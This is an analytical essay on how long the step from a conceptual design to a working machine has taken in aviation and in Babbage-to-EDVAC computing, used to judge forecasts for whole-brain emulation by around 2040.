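Another objection was that nobody has a good way to find out why a model is wrong. If the model behaves differently from the living tissue, the fault could be in the simulation, the scan or the original recording, or the model might lack some process that nobody has thought of. AI assistants could check the first three in parallel. A missing process is harder to find, and a model with enough adjustable values may fit the data well without working as the brain does.

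Speakers at the workshop suggested what such a process might be. Renaud Jolivet argued that most plans overlook glia, the brain cells other than neurons, and that researchers lack models of how glia contribute to computation. Barry Bentley reported that in *C. elegans* only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated activity are joined by a synapse, which he took as a sign that neurons also influence each other in other ways. That figure probably overstates the problem, because two neurons can be active together when a third drives both. Niccolò Zanichelli accepted that machine learning had transformed brain mapping, but doubted that wiring maps or recordings would be enough to reconstruct a human brain faithfully.

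Dalrymple himself said that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. Readers disagreed about how useful such uploads would be. A mathematics prodigy uploaded just before an exam might still solve the problems, but an uploaded physicist who couldn't build on last week's ideas would be unlikely to produce new theories. The plan might therefore meet its 2040 date with an emulation that works for only a short time, which would be much easier to achieve than one that goes on learning.

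A reader also argued that researchers should finish emulating the worm first, to check that they were measuring the right things. Dalrymple partly agreed. When someone asked how he would begin spending an imaginary $1 billion, his list included finishing the worm and making several attempts at the labelling problem.

The workshop's organisers wanted emulations before powerful AI, but the more their plan relies on AI to speed it up, the more likely powerful AI is to come first. One reader thought that any AI able to meet the 2040 date would make the project pointless. The funding was also tiny compared with the task. The three projects that won the participants' vote received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000.

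### What this does to the value of a design

If AI can do the work, a detailed design may be worth more than it used to be. Molecular nanotechnology had a careful design, but hardly anyone tried to carry it out, and fewer than 500 people work on emulation. AI systems could supply the missing labour. A roadmap listing the necessary capabilities and experiments would give them somewhere to start, and the parts people already understand could then take about as long as the chemistry and manufacturing require.

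A design can also help with forecasting by giving a minimum time for a method, which Drexler's lower bounds on performance can't do. If a method involves growing neurons at least twice, for one to three months each time, it can't take less time than that growth requires. The memo could set out a schedule only because the main steps were already known.

The minimum applies only to the method in question, and an AI might find another. The memo argues that a fundamentally better way of scanning is unlikely, because the information is spread through the whole brain in features about 15 nanometres across, and no known way of imaging a living brain comes close to that resolution. This is a good reason for doubt, but it is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, and is therefore much harder to establish than a claim that one particular method would work.

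How much a human-written design matters also depends on what the AI can do. An AI that carries out instructions well but rarely makes discoveries would benefit greatly from a good roadmap, but would get stuck where it is vague, probably at the update rules. A superintelligent AI could write a better roadmap itself. The memo estimates that if AGI were 20 years away, all the emulation work done before then, at a cost of about $3 billion, would shorten the schedule after AGI by only about three months. This is a rough guess, but it implies that today's design would hardly affect the date of emulation if superintelligence came first.

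Somebody would still have to want an emulation enough to pay for it. The memo estimates that running one would cost about $40,000 an hour, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour and an AI could do most of the same work for much less. AGI could therefore make it possible to build an emulation but remove the main commercial reason to do so. People who want to preserve themselves or someone they love might still pay, and so might scientists who want to study the brain, but the memo's schedule gives no date for when they would start.

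## Aviation: from early flying-machine designs to powered flight

The Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights in December 1903, at least four centuries after inventors began drawing flying machines. Aviation is therefore a good test of whether having a design means the machine will arrive soon. The design lag, the time from the first serious conceptual design to the first working example, is about 400 years if we start with Leonardo da Vinci, or about 100 if we start with the English baronet George Cayley.

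### Leonardo's unpublished drawings

Leonardo left some 35,000 words and 500 sketches on flying machines, air and birds, mostly from about 1485 to 1505. Peter Jakab, a curator at the Smithsonian, explains in an exhibition text for Fondazione Bracco that most of the machines were ornithopters, which stay up by flapping their wings. Leonardo drew pilots lying down or standing, working the wings with their arms or legs. He had better ideas in a short manuscript on bird flight, begun in 1505, which discusses how a bird balances its weight against the lift on its wings and how a pilot might keep a machine level by shifting position.

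Historians disagree about whether Leonardo had given up on flapping wings by then. Jakab thinks he never did, but Museo Galileo's *Water as Microscope of Nature* describes him as having turned to soaring on the wind. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, practical trials of his "large bird" failed.

A flapping machine of this kind could not have worked because people are too weak for their weight. Cayley later estimated that one horsepower equals the work of six men. The Wrights' aeroplane of 1905 carried about 66 pounds per horsepower, and at that rate one man could keep only 11 pounds in the air. People have since flown under their own power, but only in very light, slow aircraft made of materials that Leonardo didn't have.

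Other inventors could not improve on Leonardo's flying-machine designs because they didn't know about them. As Shapiro (2006) points out in *Da Vinci could have used a publicist*, Leonardo never published a treatise or let his manuscripts circulate widely. The notebooks began to surface only after 1800, when Cayley already had a better design. The 400 years between Leonardo's designs and powered flight are therefore weak evidence of how long engineers take to build a sound design once they can read it.

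### Cayley's fixed wing

Cayley engraved his design on a small silver disk in 1799. Earlier inventors had expected flapping wings to provide both lift and thrust. As Ackroyd (2011) explains in *Sir George Cayley*, the new idea was to use a fixed wing for lift and a separate mechanism for thrust. On the back of the disk, Cayley drew the force of the air on a wing and divided it into lift and drag.

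Cayley tested the idea in 1804 by fixing a square of paper to the end of a rotating arm, driving the arm with a weight falling down the stairwell of his house, and measuring the lift at different angles. He also made a glider from a kite and a stick. It weighed less than four ounces and descended at an angle of 18 degrees at 15 feet per second. A Manchester student built a replica in 1983, and it flew at the angle and speed Cayley had recorded.

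In 1809 Cayley wrote in *On Aerial Navigation* that flying would "soon be brought home to man's general convenience", at speeds of 20 to 100 miles per hour. He believed that he had "long since accomplished" steadiness, safety and steering. He thought the only thing lacking was an engine that produced more power for its weight than animal muscle, and that a steam engine could be made light enough.

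Cayley was right that the engine mattered, but he was wrong about the steering and 94 years too early. Part of his confidence came from a misleading news report that a Viennese watchmaker called Degen had raised himself into the air by muscle power. Cayley didn't know that a balloon had supported most of Degen's weight. He reasoned that a steam engine that did the work of six men but weighed only as much as one could lift itself and five passengers.

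His own figures for wings should have made him more cautious. He calculated that a machine and pilot weighing 200 pounds together would need a pull of 21 pounds at 35 feet per second. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds per second, so the power required is

21 × 35 ÷ 550 = 1.34 horsepower

Cayley estimated that a steam engine, with fuel and water for an hour, would weigh 153 to 163 pounds per horsepower. A 1.34-horsepower engine would therefore weigh at least 205 pounds, more than the whole aircraft and its pilot.

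The Wrights flew 104 years after Cayley engraved his design on the silver disk. Neglect may explain some of the delay, since nobody found the first of Cayley's aeronautical notebooks until 1926, but he had published the main ideas in a journal. He understood the principle of the aeroplane, measured some of the forces and flew a model. His case therefore counts against the claim that emulation must arrive within a century because researchers understand what it requires.

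### Steam aircraft and gliders

In the 1840s two English engineers, William Henson and John Stringfellow, designed an aircraft with a fixed wing, a steam engine and propellers. Henson patented it as a large passenger aircraft, and the two men tested models but never built the full-size version. The design looked much more like a modern aeroplane than anything Leonardo had drawn, but piloted powered flight was still about 60 years away. Henson and Stringfellow lacked a light enough engine and a tested way of controlling the aircraft.

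When the inventor Hiram Maxim began his experiments, most people doubted that a large machine could lift itself. Steam engines eventually became light enough, and in about 1894 a machine weighing 8,000 pounds, evidently Maxim's, lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles per hour. Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that it failed because nobody could balance or steer it (*Some Aeronautical Experiments*, 1901).

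The German engineer Otto Lilienthal began with balance and left the engine for later. He made about 2,000 glides from hills, some of them longer than 1,000 feet, and steered by shifting his body. Wilbur Wright calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. When Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, he had neither an engine nor a way to respond quickly enough to gusts.

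### What the Wrights added

Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago that inventors had largely solved the problems of wings and engines. Once someone solved balancing and steering, he said, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". He and his brother Orville, who made bicycles in Ohio, had already tried a solution on their first glider in 1900. The pilot twisted the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other and rose. A small movable surface in front controlled climbing and diving.

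The controls worked well, but the wings didn't produce enough lift. According to Lilienthal's tables, the glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of 21 miles per hour. It actually needed an angle of nearly 20 degrees in a wind of about 25 miles per hour. A larger glider in 1901 also produced too little lift.

The Wright brothers suspected an error in Lilienthal's measurements or in Smeaton's coefficient, an eighteenth-century figure for the force of air on a flat surface, according to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*. Smeaton's figure was much too high. By Ackroyd's calculation, it comes to about 1.9 in modern units for a square plate, while the accepted value is 1.14. Cayley had obtained a better figure, about 1.5, in 1804. So a design can have the right parts and still fail because it relies on a wrong number, and the error can go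 uncorrected for over a century.

Back home, the Wrights built a wind tunnel and took thousands of readings, as *The Wright Brothers* recounts. They then designed new wings and propellers and built their own petrol engine. Their best flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. American Heritage's *How Wilbur Wright Taught Europe to Fly* dates the first practical aeroplane to October 1905, when the brothers could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour. In a letter from that July, printed in *Letters of Aviation Pioneers* (Wright, Wright and Langley), Wilbur complained of "previously unsuspected" problems at almost every step.

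| Design | Years until 1903 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardo, about 1485–1505 | About 400–420 | Enough power, a fixed wing and reliable control |
| Cayley, 1799 | 104 | A light engine, better lift measurements and control in gusts |
| Henson and Stringfellow, 1840s | About 60 | A light engine and reliable control |
| Lilienthal, from about 1891 | About 12 | An engine, better lift measurements and quicker control |

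These waits would have been hard to estimate from the designs. Cayley's general layout was sound, but he was wrong to think that control was already solved, since it was one of the last problems anyone solved.

### How engine weight predicts the date

The weight of engines was a better guide. Suppose an aircraft can carry c pounds for each horsepower, and its engine weighs e pounds per horsepower. The engine's share of the total weight is then

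e ÷ c

If the share is 100% or more, the aircraft can't lift its own engine. If it is less, the remainder has to cover the wings, pilot and fuel.

In December 1905 the Wrights wrote to a French journal that a well-designed aeroplane could carry 30 kilograms (66 pounds) per horsepower. *Wilbur Wright in France 1908-09* (2017) summarises the letter. The 1901 and 1886 engine weights in the table are from Octave Chanute, an engineer and glider designer who introduced Wilbur's Chicago speech.

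| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Share of the aircraft's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley's proposed steam engine, 1809, with fuel and water | 153–163 | 232–247% |
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | 303% |
| Lightest steam engine, a marine one, about 1886 | 60 | 91% |
| Petrol engine, 1901 | 12.5–15 | 19–23% |
| Light steam engine, 1901 | 10 | 15% |
| The Wrights' petrol engine, 1905 | 16–20 | 24–30% |

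In 1886 even the lightest engine would have left only 9% of the weight for everything else. By 1901 engines were light enough to leave plenty of weight to spare. The Wrights didn't need the best engine available, and theirs was heavier for its power than the ones Chanute described.

We can use the same figures to estimate when engines became light enough for flight. The lightest steam engines went from 60 to 10 pounds per horsepower in 15 years, so their weight per horsepower halved about every six years. An aircraft that can devote a third of its weight to the engine needs one that weighs at most 22 pounds per horsepower. On a steady trend, engineers would have reached that in about 1894, or in about 1891 if the engine could take up half the weight. Maxim's machine lifted itself at about that time, and controlled flight followed within 13 years.

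This calculation relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1886 had the 1901 figures or knew that an aeroplane would carry 66 pounds per horsepower. But a forecaster could have used Cayley's figures, which imply a higher value of 150 pounds per horsepower because he left out the drag of the body and losses in propulsion. If the forecaster had allowed a third of the weight for the engine, the same trend would have given a date of about 1888. That is 15 years too early, but much closer than Cayley's "soon" in 1809.

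The Wrights denied that heavy engines had delayed flight, and told the French journal that motors designed 50 years earlier would have been good enough. This is hard to reconcile with Chanute's figures unless they had some unusually light experimental engine in mind. But they were right that better wings and propellers reduce the power an aircraft needs. In 1908, according to a French newspaper, Wilbur flew with 25 horsepower while French aviators wanted at least 50. The French had compensated for less efficient machines with bigger engines.

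Even a good forecast of engine weight gave only the earliest plausible date for powered flight, because someone also had to work out how to control the aircraft. Progress on control was hard to extrapolate because it had no measure like pounds per horsepower. Forecasters of emulation have the same difficulty with update rules.

### Forecasts made just before success

In September 1901, the month of Wilbur's speech, a leading astronomer, Simon Newcomb, was much more pessimistic. He argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that carrying even one person from place to place would require "some new metal or some new force". Doubling every dimension of a machine raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be made by a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

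The geometry is correct, but lift also increases with the square of speed. The larger machine has to support twice as much weight on each square foot of wing, so it must fly about 41% faster, which takes roughly 41% more power per pound. Whether this disadvantage rules out flight depends on how much engines weigh, and Newcomb gave no figures for that. Chanute had those figures, and told the Chicago engineers there was "some hope" that people would eventually fly, at least for limited purposes.

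Newcomb was still doubtful in October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. In an article quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he wrote that an aeroplane stays up only by moving fast, and asked of the pilot, "How is he ever going to stop?" Lilienthal had already landed about 2,000 times. The Wrights had landed gliders at more than 20 miles per hour without injury, and Wilbur had described this in his speech two years earlier. But Newcomb did not rule out flight forever. He wrote in the same article, also quoted by Today in Science History, that the twentieth century would quite likely see natural forces that let people fly between continents.

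After a piloted machine built by Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian, failed, a New York Times editorial that month suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build one that worked. *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* notes that Orville Wright wrote in his diary on the day of the editorial that the brothers had started assembling their aeroplane.

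Outsiders may have missed the evidence, but Wilbur had more of it than almost anyone. By one account, he predicted after the disappointing glider trials of 1901 that people would fly, but not in his lifetime. In a 1908 speech quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he recalled telling Orville it would take 50 years. Orville remembered the figure as a thousand. All three versions are later recollections, so his exact words are uncertain, but they agree that he was very pessimistic two years before he succeeded. Within weeks of those trials, he told engineers in Chicago that control was the one major problem left, so he knew roughly what remained to be done but not how long it would take him.

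These forecasts show that an expert's pessimism about emulation is weak evidence that it is far off, just as Cayley's optimism was weak evidence that flight was near. They don't show how often experts are wrong, since people repeat them because they turned out so badly.

### Kokotajlo on birds and brains

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has used this history to argue about when AI might match human intelligence. In an essay comparing birds with aeroplanes and brains with artificial neural networks, he imagines an optimist and a sceptic before powered flight. The optimist expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching bird muscle's power-to-weight ratio. The sceptic replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, or what their feathers do.

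Kokotajlo's research assistant then collected data on real engines, which showed that flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle, the threshold Cayley had named in 1809. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. He suggests that human-level AI might similarly follow soon after computers can train a network as large as the brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime.

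He argues that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build, for two reasons. Extra power lets engineers use simpler, less efficient designs, and evolution tends to produce complicated bodies even when a simple machine would do the job.

The history of engines broadly supports Kokotajlo, as does the French aviators' use of larger engines. But he calls the precedent weak evidence, and it is only one case. Fusion power is a possible counterexample, since physicists have long known which temperatures and pressures they need but still have no commercial power station. Flight may also be unusually easy to achieve, since a great variety of animals fly but human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Wilbur Wright said in a legal deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, that the variety of flying animals had given him hope.

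The argument is much less encouraging for emulation. Aircraft designers could leave out feathers and flapping because they wanted a machine that flew, not a copy of a particular bird. AI developers have similar freedom, but people emulating a brain don't. If Kokotajlo is right, growing computing power should produce a different kind of mind sooner than a copy of an existing one.

Part of his reasoning still supports the case for emulation. Synapses could have evolved to contain a thousand kinds of protein even if only a few affect behaviour in ways that an emulation must capture, so we can't infer from the number of proteins how detailed the model must be.

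## Computing: from Babbage's engines to the stored-program computer

The English mathematician Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s, about a century before anyone built a programmable computer. His design needed only gear wheels, levers and punched cards, which already existed, whereas aviation had to wait for a light engine. A 1945 design for an electronic computer led to working machines within four years.

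People often confuse Babbage's three main designs.

| Machine | Designed | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference Engine No. 1 | From 1821 | Calculating and printing tables | Work stopped in 1833 with about half of the 25,000 parts made |
| Analytical Engine | From 1834, with revisions until 1871 | Any sequence of arithmetical operations | Babbage made only small test pieces |
| Difference Engine No. 2 | 1847–49 | Tables again, with a third as many parts | The Science Museum in London finished the calculating section in 1991 and the printer in 2002 |

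### Tables made by addition

Astronomers, navigators and bankers relied on printed tables of logarithms and other functions, and the tables contained many mistakes. In 1821, while checking astronomical tables with a friend, Babbage said he wished the calculations "had been executed by steam". In *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*, Doron Swade, the Science Museum curator who led the building of Difference Engine No. 2, describes the machine that followed.

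A difference engine produces a table using only addition. Take the cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64. Subtracting each from the next gives 7, 19 and 37, and doing the same to those gives 12 and 18, which differ by 6. For cubes this third difference is always 6, so the machine can work back up to the next cube:

6 + 18 = 24

24 + 37 = 61

61 + 64 = 125

The same method works for any polynomial, and over short stretches a polynomial can closely approximate a logarithm or a sine.

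In 1823 the British government gave Babbage £1,500 to start work, but nobody seems to have written down what else it had agreed to pay. *Babbage, Charles* (Swade, 2004) describes how the project ended. Babbage's engineer, Joseph Clement, had assembled about a seventh of the machine by late 1832, and that piece still works. In March 1833 Clement stopped work after an argument over compensation for moving to a new workshop beside Babbage's house. He had made nearly all of the roughly 12,000 parts for the calculating section but hardly any for the printer. The government had spent £17,478, enough to buy 22 steam locomotives at the price of one built in 1831.

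### Store, mill and cards

Babbage began the Analytical Engine the following year. A difference engine can only repeat one procedure, whereas the new machine could add, subtract, multiply and divide in any order. It kept numbers in a "store" and brought them to a "mill" for processing, much as a modern computer separates memory from processor. Swade explains in *Automatic Computation* that Babbage separated the two to save money. The processing machinery was complicated, so he wanted to build it once instead of attaching a copy to every number.

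Babbage planned to put the instructions on punched cards, an idea he took in 1836 from the Jacquard loom, which used them to weave patterns. For the calculation (a + b) × c, an operation card would set the mill to add, and variable cards would specify which columns of the store held a and b and where to put the sum. Another operation card would set the mill to multiply, with variable cards for the sum and c. The engine could also repeat a group of cards, and its next step could depend on a result.

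According to *Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, 1838* (Bromley, 1982), the 1838 version would have handled 40-digit numbers, stood about 15 feet high and been about the size and weight of a small railway locomotive. Adding five numbers would have taken about 28 seconds.

### How complete the drawings were

Babbage left a great deal of material on the engine. The Science Museum Group's *Drawings of the Analytical Engine* lists 183 drawings from 1834 to 1849 alone, including about 30 distinct overall plans. He also left thousands of pages of notebooks, and sheets in a symbolic notation he invented to record how the parts moved.

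Even so, nobody could have built the engine from these papers without further design work. The team behind Plan 28, a British project to build it, could not work out a consistent machine from the mechanical drawings alone (Swade, 2016, *Spring 2016 report to the Computer Conservation Society*). They didn't know whether Babbage had completed any version of the design, or how much was missing.

Tim Robinson, a retired engineer, then spent about ten years analysing the archive. *Analytical Engine Project Report* (Swade, 2025) describes his computer simulation of Babbage's method of division. After Robinson corrected a few small faults, the simulation passed random tests equivalent to about five years of continuous cranking. This is good evidence that Babbage's logic was sound, at least for division, one of the hardest operations.

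The mechanical design still has large gaps. *Framework of The Analytical Engine* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Babbage drew most of the main mechanisms in great detail but never specified the overall frame or most of the control linkages. Taken literally, many of the drawings show a stack of 32 solid plates, which would make the mill almost impossible to assemble or repair. The Analytical Engine was therefore a very detailed conceptual design, but it was not complete enough to build from.

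The programming was unfinished too. Bromley found about two dozen sample programs, but no clear list of the instructions a user could give. Maurice Wilkes, who had led the building of EDSAC, one of the first stored-program computers, concludes in *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines* (1991) that Babbage was not clear enough about the details to write a convincing project proposal.

The engine could not calculate which column of the store to use next, which made some repetitive calculations awkward. This probably wouldn't have stopped it from being useful. Bromley points out that two American machines of the 1940s, the Harvard Mark I and ENIAC, had the same limitation, and both worked.

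### Whether Victorian workshops could make the parts

Two sets of working machines are evidence against the claim, often made in popular histories, that Victorian machining was not precise enough to build a difference engine. In the 2012 exchange about the history of technology, one reader similarly said that the technology to build one did not exist in 1822, or was far too expensive.

Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, read an article about Babbage's engine in 1834 and decided to build his own. He and his son Edvard, who was a teenager when they started, finished a prototype with a wooden frame in 1843, using hand tools and a primitive lathe. According to the Computer History Museum's *Georg & Edvard Scheutz*, the prototype produced the first tables that a machine had both calculated and printed. Larger metal versions followed in 1853 and 1859.

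The Scheutz engines show that people could build a working difference engine with quite simple tools. But these engines were smaller and less reliable than Babbage's design, so they don't show that his standards were excessive. Bromley blames the unreliability largely on the lack of locks, which Babbage used to push each wheel back into its exact position before a small error could spread.

The Science Museum's build is better evidence about precision. Museum staff measured surviving parts of the first engine and found that Clement could repeat a dimension to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch. They made the parts for Difference Engine No. 2 on modern machines, but the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* reports that the parts were never made more precisely than Babbage could have managed. The calculating section completed its first full-scale calculation, the first 100 seventh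 powers, in November 1991.

The build also shows how much work can remain when a design looks finished. Babbage's 20 main drawings did not specify tolerances, materials or manufacturing methods, so a contractor spent about six months producing 50 new ones. The mechanism for carrying tens could not work as drawn, and Bromley fixed it by reversing some of the parts. Babbage had also forgotten to include a way to lock the wheels after the operator set the starting numbers. Even parts made on computer-controlled machines needed adjustment by hand, and the assembled engine kept jamming for months.

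None of these problems required a new scientific discovery, and the team solved them all with techniques Babbage could have used. The drawings therefore came close to being enabling by Szabo's standard.

But the museum had a cheaper way to make identical parts. The calculating section has 4,000 parts made to about 1,000 designs, and modern machines could make the repeated parts quickly. Victorian workshops had little comparable equipment, so Babbage could have had the precision he needed, but only at great expense. Clement's former employee Joseph Whitworth patented a new kind of gear-cutting machine in 1835, but Robinson notes that engineers could not adapt the process to the straight-toothed gears Babbage needed until 1889.

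We can't draw the same conclusion about the Analytical Engine, which was far larger and had much longer chains of moving parts. Nobody has built one, and Robinson expects it to be much harder to assemble and maintain than Difference Engine No. 2.

### Why Babbage did not build it

The failure of the first engine made money hard to find. In 1842 the government withdrew its support after consulting the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, who called that engine "useless". Babbage then met the prime minister, Robert Peel, to propose a new way of paying for his engines, but they argued and Babbage left without explaining it.

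No one funded the Analytical Engine, and historians disagree about whether Babbage ever sought money for it. Wilkes says he never asked the government to support it. Weissberger's *Charles Babbage, 'Irascible Genius,' and the First Computer* reports a lecture in which Swade said that Babbage advised the government to switch to the new machine and later looked for funding abroad.

Babbage had also lost the workshop with the skills to make his parts when he quarrelled with Clement. He kept a draughtsman and went on designing, but made no serious attempt to build a full-size Analytical Engine before 1857, and his later efforts were sporadic. In the 1860s he experimented with casting metal under pressure to make identical parts more cheaply.

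He also kept replacing his designs. Robinson (2015), in *The Analytical Engine*, calls this a clear case of the perfect being the enemy of the good. Redesign did bring improvements, since the last plans of the 1840s led to the much simpler Difference Engine No. 2. But a workshop needs a fixed layout to make a machine's parts, and Babbage never settled on one.

Demand was weak too, at least for difference engines. Experts in England, Sweden and France doubted that they were worth having. Wilkes explains that an engine did only the last stage of making a table. Mathematicians still had to choose the formulas and calculate the starting values, and they could already find most mistakes by taking differences by hand.

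The Scheutz engines were a test of demand. An observatory in Albany, New York, bought one for £1,000 and hardly used it. The British government paid for another, and its staff used it for a volume of life tables in 1864, but the machine was unreliable and did not save the money they had hoped it would. Both Scheutzes died bankrupt. Wilkes thinks the government was right to stop paying for Babbage's version in 1842.

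The Analytical Engine would have been much more useful. Babbage imagined one in every capital and university, and Wilkes considers that realistic. But Wilkes knew what computers had gone on to do. In the 1840s, no institution had both a backlog of calculations for such a machine and the budget to build it.

### From relays to stored programs

When programmable computers arrived, their builders did not work from Babbage's plans. Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, knew of Babbage and had seen a small piece of the first engine. But Bromley notes that nobody examined Babbage's papers in detail until 1969, so the papers can have had only a superficial influence.

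In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He showed that a single "universal" machine could do the work of any other if its tape also held a description of the other machine. Turing was trying to settle a question in mathematical logic, and his paper contained no electrical or mechanical design. Like Drexler's calculations about nanotechnology, it showed what was possible, but not how to build it or when anyone would.

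Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, finished a mechanical computer in 1938. It never worked reliably, so he turned to telephone relays, which are switches that an electric current can open and close. His Z3, finished in Berlin in 1941, had about 2,000 relays and read its program from punched film. Some of the money came from a German aviation research institute that wanted calculations for aircraft design. The Z3 had no instruction for choosing its next step based on a result, so in that respect it was less advanced than the Analytical Engine.

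Zuse's trouble with moving metal parts suggests that they were part of Babbage's problem too. Relays were a standard product that telephone companies already used in enormous numbers, so Zuse did not have to invent or manufacture them.

In June 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a draft report on the EDVAC, a planned successor to the ENIAC. It described a computer that would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data. A program could then alter its own instructions, including the part that specified where in memory to find a number, which solved the problem Babbage had met with the columns of his store.

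The report circulated widely, and British teams were the first to run stored-program computers. At Manchester, Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn had found a way to store numbers as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube. They built a small computer mainly to test this memory, and it ran its first program on 21 June 1948. Wilkes's EDSAC, at Cambridge, ran its first program on 6 May 1949, printing a table of squares. The EDVAC itself was not running until the early 1950s.

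### Why the waits were so different

The table gives the design lag for each case. For the Analytical Engine, this is the time from Babbage's 1837 description to the first machine of roughly the same kind.

| Design | First working example | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Difference engine, 1822 | Scheutz prototype, 1843 | 21 |
| Analytical Engine, 1837 | Z3, 1941, or ENIAC, 1945 | 104 or 108 |
| Difference Engine No. 2, 1849 | Science Museum, 1991 | 142 |
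| Turing's universal machine, 1936 | Manchester machine, 1948 | 12 |
| EDVAC report, 1945 | Manchester machine, 1948 | 3 |

Difference Engine No. 2 had by far the most complete drawings, but also the longest delay before anyone built it. The EDVAC report left out nearly all the electronics, yet engineers had a working machine in three years. The amount of detail in these designs was therefore a poor guide to when a working machine would follow.

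The circumstances in which people wrote the designs were a better guide to when the machines would arrive. By 1945 the ENIAC, with about 18,000 electronic valves, was nearly finished. Wartime radar work had produced cathode-ray tubes and mercury delay lines, both of which could serve as memory, and engineers who knew how to use them. The US Army had paid for the ENIAC because it needed firing tables for artillery, and laboratories on both sides of the Atlantic had calculations waiting.

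| Project | Components on hand | Funding | Waiting customer | Trained team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine, 1837 | Wheels and cards, but no complete frame or control linkages | None beyond Babbage's own money | None | A draughtsman and a few workmen |
| Z3, 1941 | Telephone relays | Modest, partly from the state | Aircraft designers | Zuse and a small group |
| EDVAC-type machines, 1945–49 | Valves, with memory nearly ready | Armed forces, governments and universities | Armed forces and scientists | ENIAC and radar engineers |
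| Emulation, 2026 | Microscopes and fast computers, but no adequate update rules | Small and uncertain | Neuroscientists want brain maps, but few people would pay to run an emulation | Fewer than 500 people worldwide |

On this comparison, emulation is closer to the Analytical Engine than to the EDVAC. It has an advantage that Babbage lacked, since other industries are paying to improve the computers it needs and neuroscientists have their own reasons for mapping brains. But Babbage could in principle have finished his design on paper, whereas working out the update rules of a synapse requires experiments.

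Readers in the 2012 exchange drew a different lesson from these machines, partly because they mixed them up. One argued that a century between a "working blueprint" and its implementation had a precedent, citing the time from the Difference Engine in 1822 to the ENIAC in 1946. The reader took the ENIAC to be the first Turing-complete computer (one that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory). But the ENIAC was not a difference engine, and the Scheutzes had one working in 1843. The design with a gap of about a century was the Analytical Engine, which had no working blueprint.

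The mechanical engines that engineers built a few decades after Babbage's first design were the Scheutzes' difference engines. Another reader mistook them for analytical engines. The wait for an analytical engine was more than a century, rather than decades, even though its designer understood its principles very well.

With the dates corrected, Babbage's case still doesn't contradict the claim that nobody has taken "hundreds of years" to build something they understood. The delay does exceed the 100-year limit that one commenter put on emulation if we count calendar years, but the commenter was counting years of technological development. The delay looks much shorter on that measure because hardly anyone worked on a general-purpose computer between Babbage's death in 1871 and the 1930s. Difference Engine No. 2 took 142 years to appear, but the museum built its calculating section within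 six years of someone proposing it.

The three-year wait after the EDVAC report is also a little misleading, because von Neumann wrote the report after other people had done much of the hard work on components. The wait was twelve years if measured from Turing's paper, which came before those components were ready. A working emulation might follow a design as quickly as a working computer followed the EDVAC report if somebody wrote the design after finding the update rules, but Sandberg and Bostrom wrote theirs before anyone had found them.

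## What the historical cases allow one to infer

In aviation and computing, the lag between design and working machine ranges from three years to more than a century, depending on the machine and on which design is counted as the first. Two histories are too few to support a forecast. Readers in the 2012 exchange offered several more cases, mostly as counterexamples to the claim that nobody takes centuries to build something they understand.

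### The other cases in the debate

| Starting point | What existed at the start | Later machine | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero of Alexandria, first century AD | A toy ball that steam made spin | Newcomen's steam engine, about 1711 | About 1,650 |
| Richard Edgeworth, 1768 | An unfinished steam carriage | Motorcars on sale, late 1880s | About 120 |
| Edmond Becquerel, 1839 | The discovery that light can produce a current | Bell Labs' silicon solar cell, 1954 | 115 |
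| Jules Verne, 1865 | A novel about a cannon that fires people at the Moon | None | 161 so far |
| Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, 1897 | A formula for how much fuel a rocket needs | Sputnik, 1957 | 60 |

Only Tsiolkovsky clearly had a conceptual design. His formula was

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Reaching orbit takes a gain in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, the rocket must weigh about 23 times as much at the start as at the end, so about 96% of its starting weight has to be propellant. Engineers could see from this that they needed faster exhaust, lighter tanks, or a rocket that dropped its empty parts on the way up. By 1903 Tsiolkovsky had proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, as many later rockets did.

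One reader pointed to an earlier rocket design, which Nikolai Kibalchich drew in 1881 while awaiting execution. Counting from that design would make the wait 76 years, but nobody published the drawing until 1918, so it has the same weakness as Leonardo's notebooks.

Verne also did some arithmetic, but his method could not have worked. His cannon was 900 feet long, and a shell that reached the necessary speed in that distance would have crushed its passengers with more than 20,000 times the force of gravity. People reached the Moon by rocket 104 years after the novel appeared.

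Hero also described temple doors opened by heated air, so he knew that heat could do work. But he left no plan for an engine to replace human or animal muscle. As one commenter argued, failing to notice a possibility is different from conceiving of a machine and then taking centuries to build it. Becquerel likewise discovered an effect but did not design a power source.

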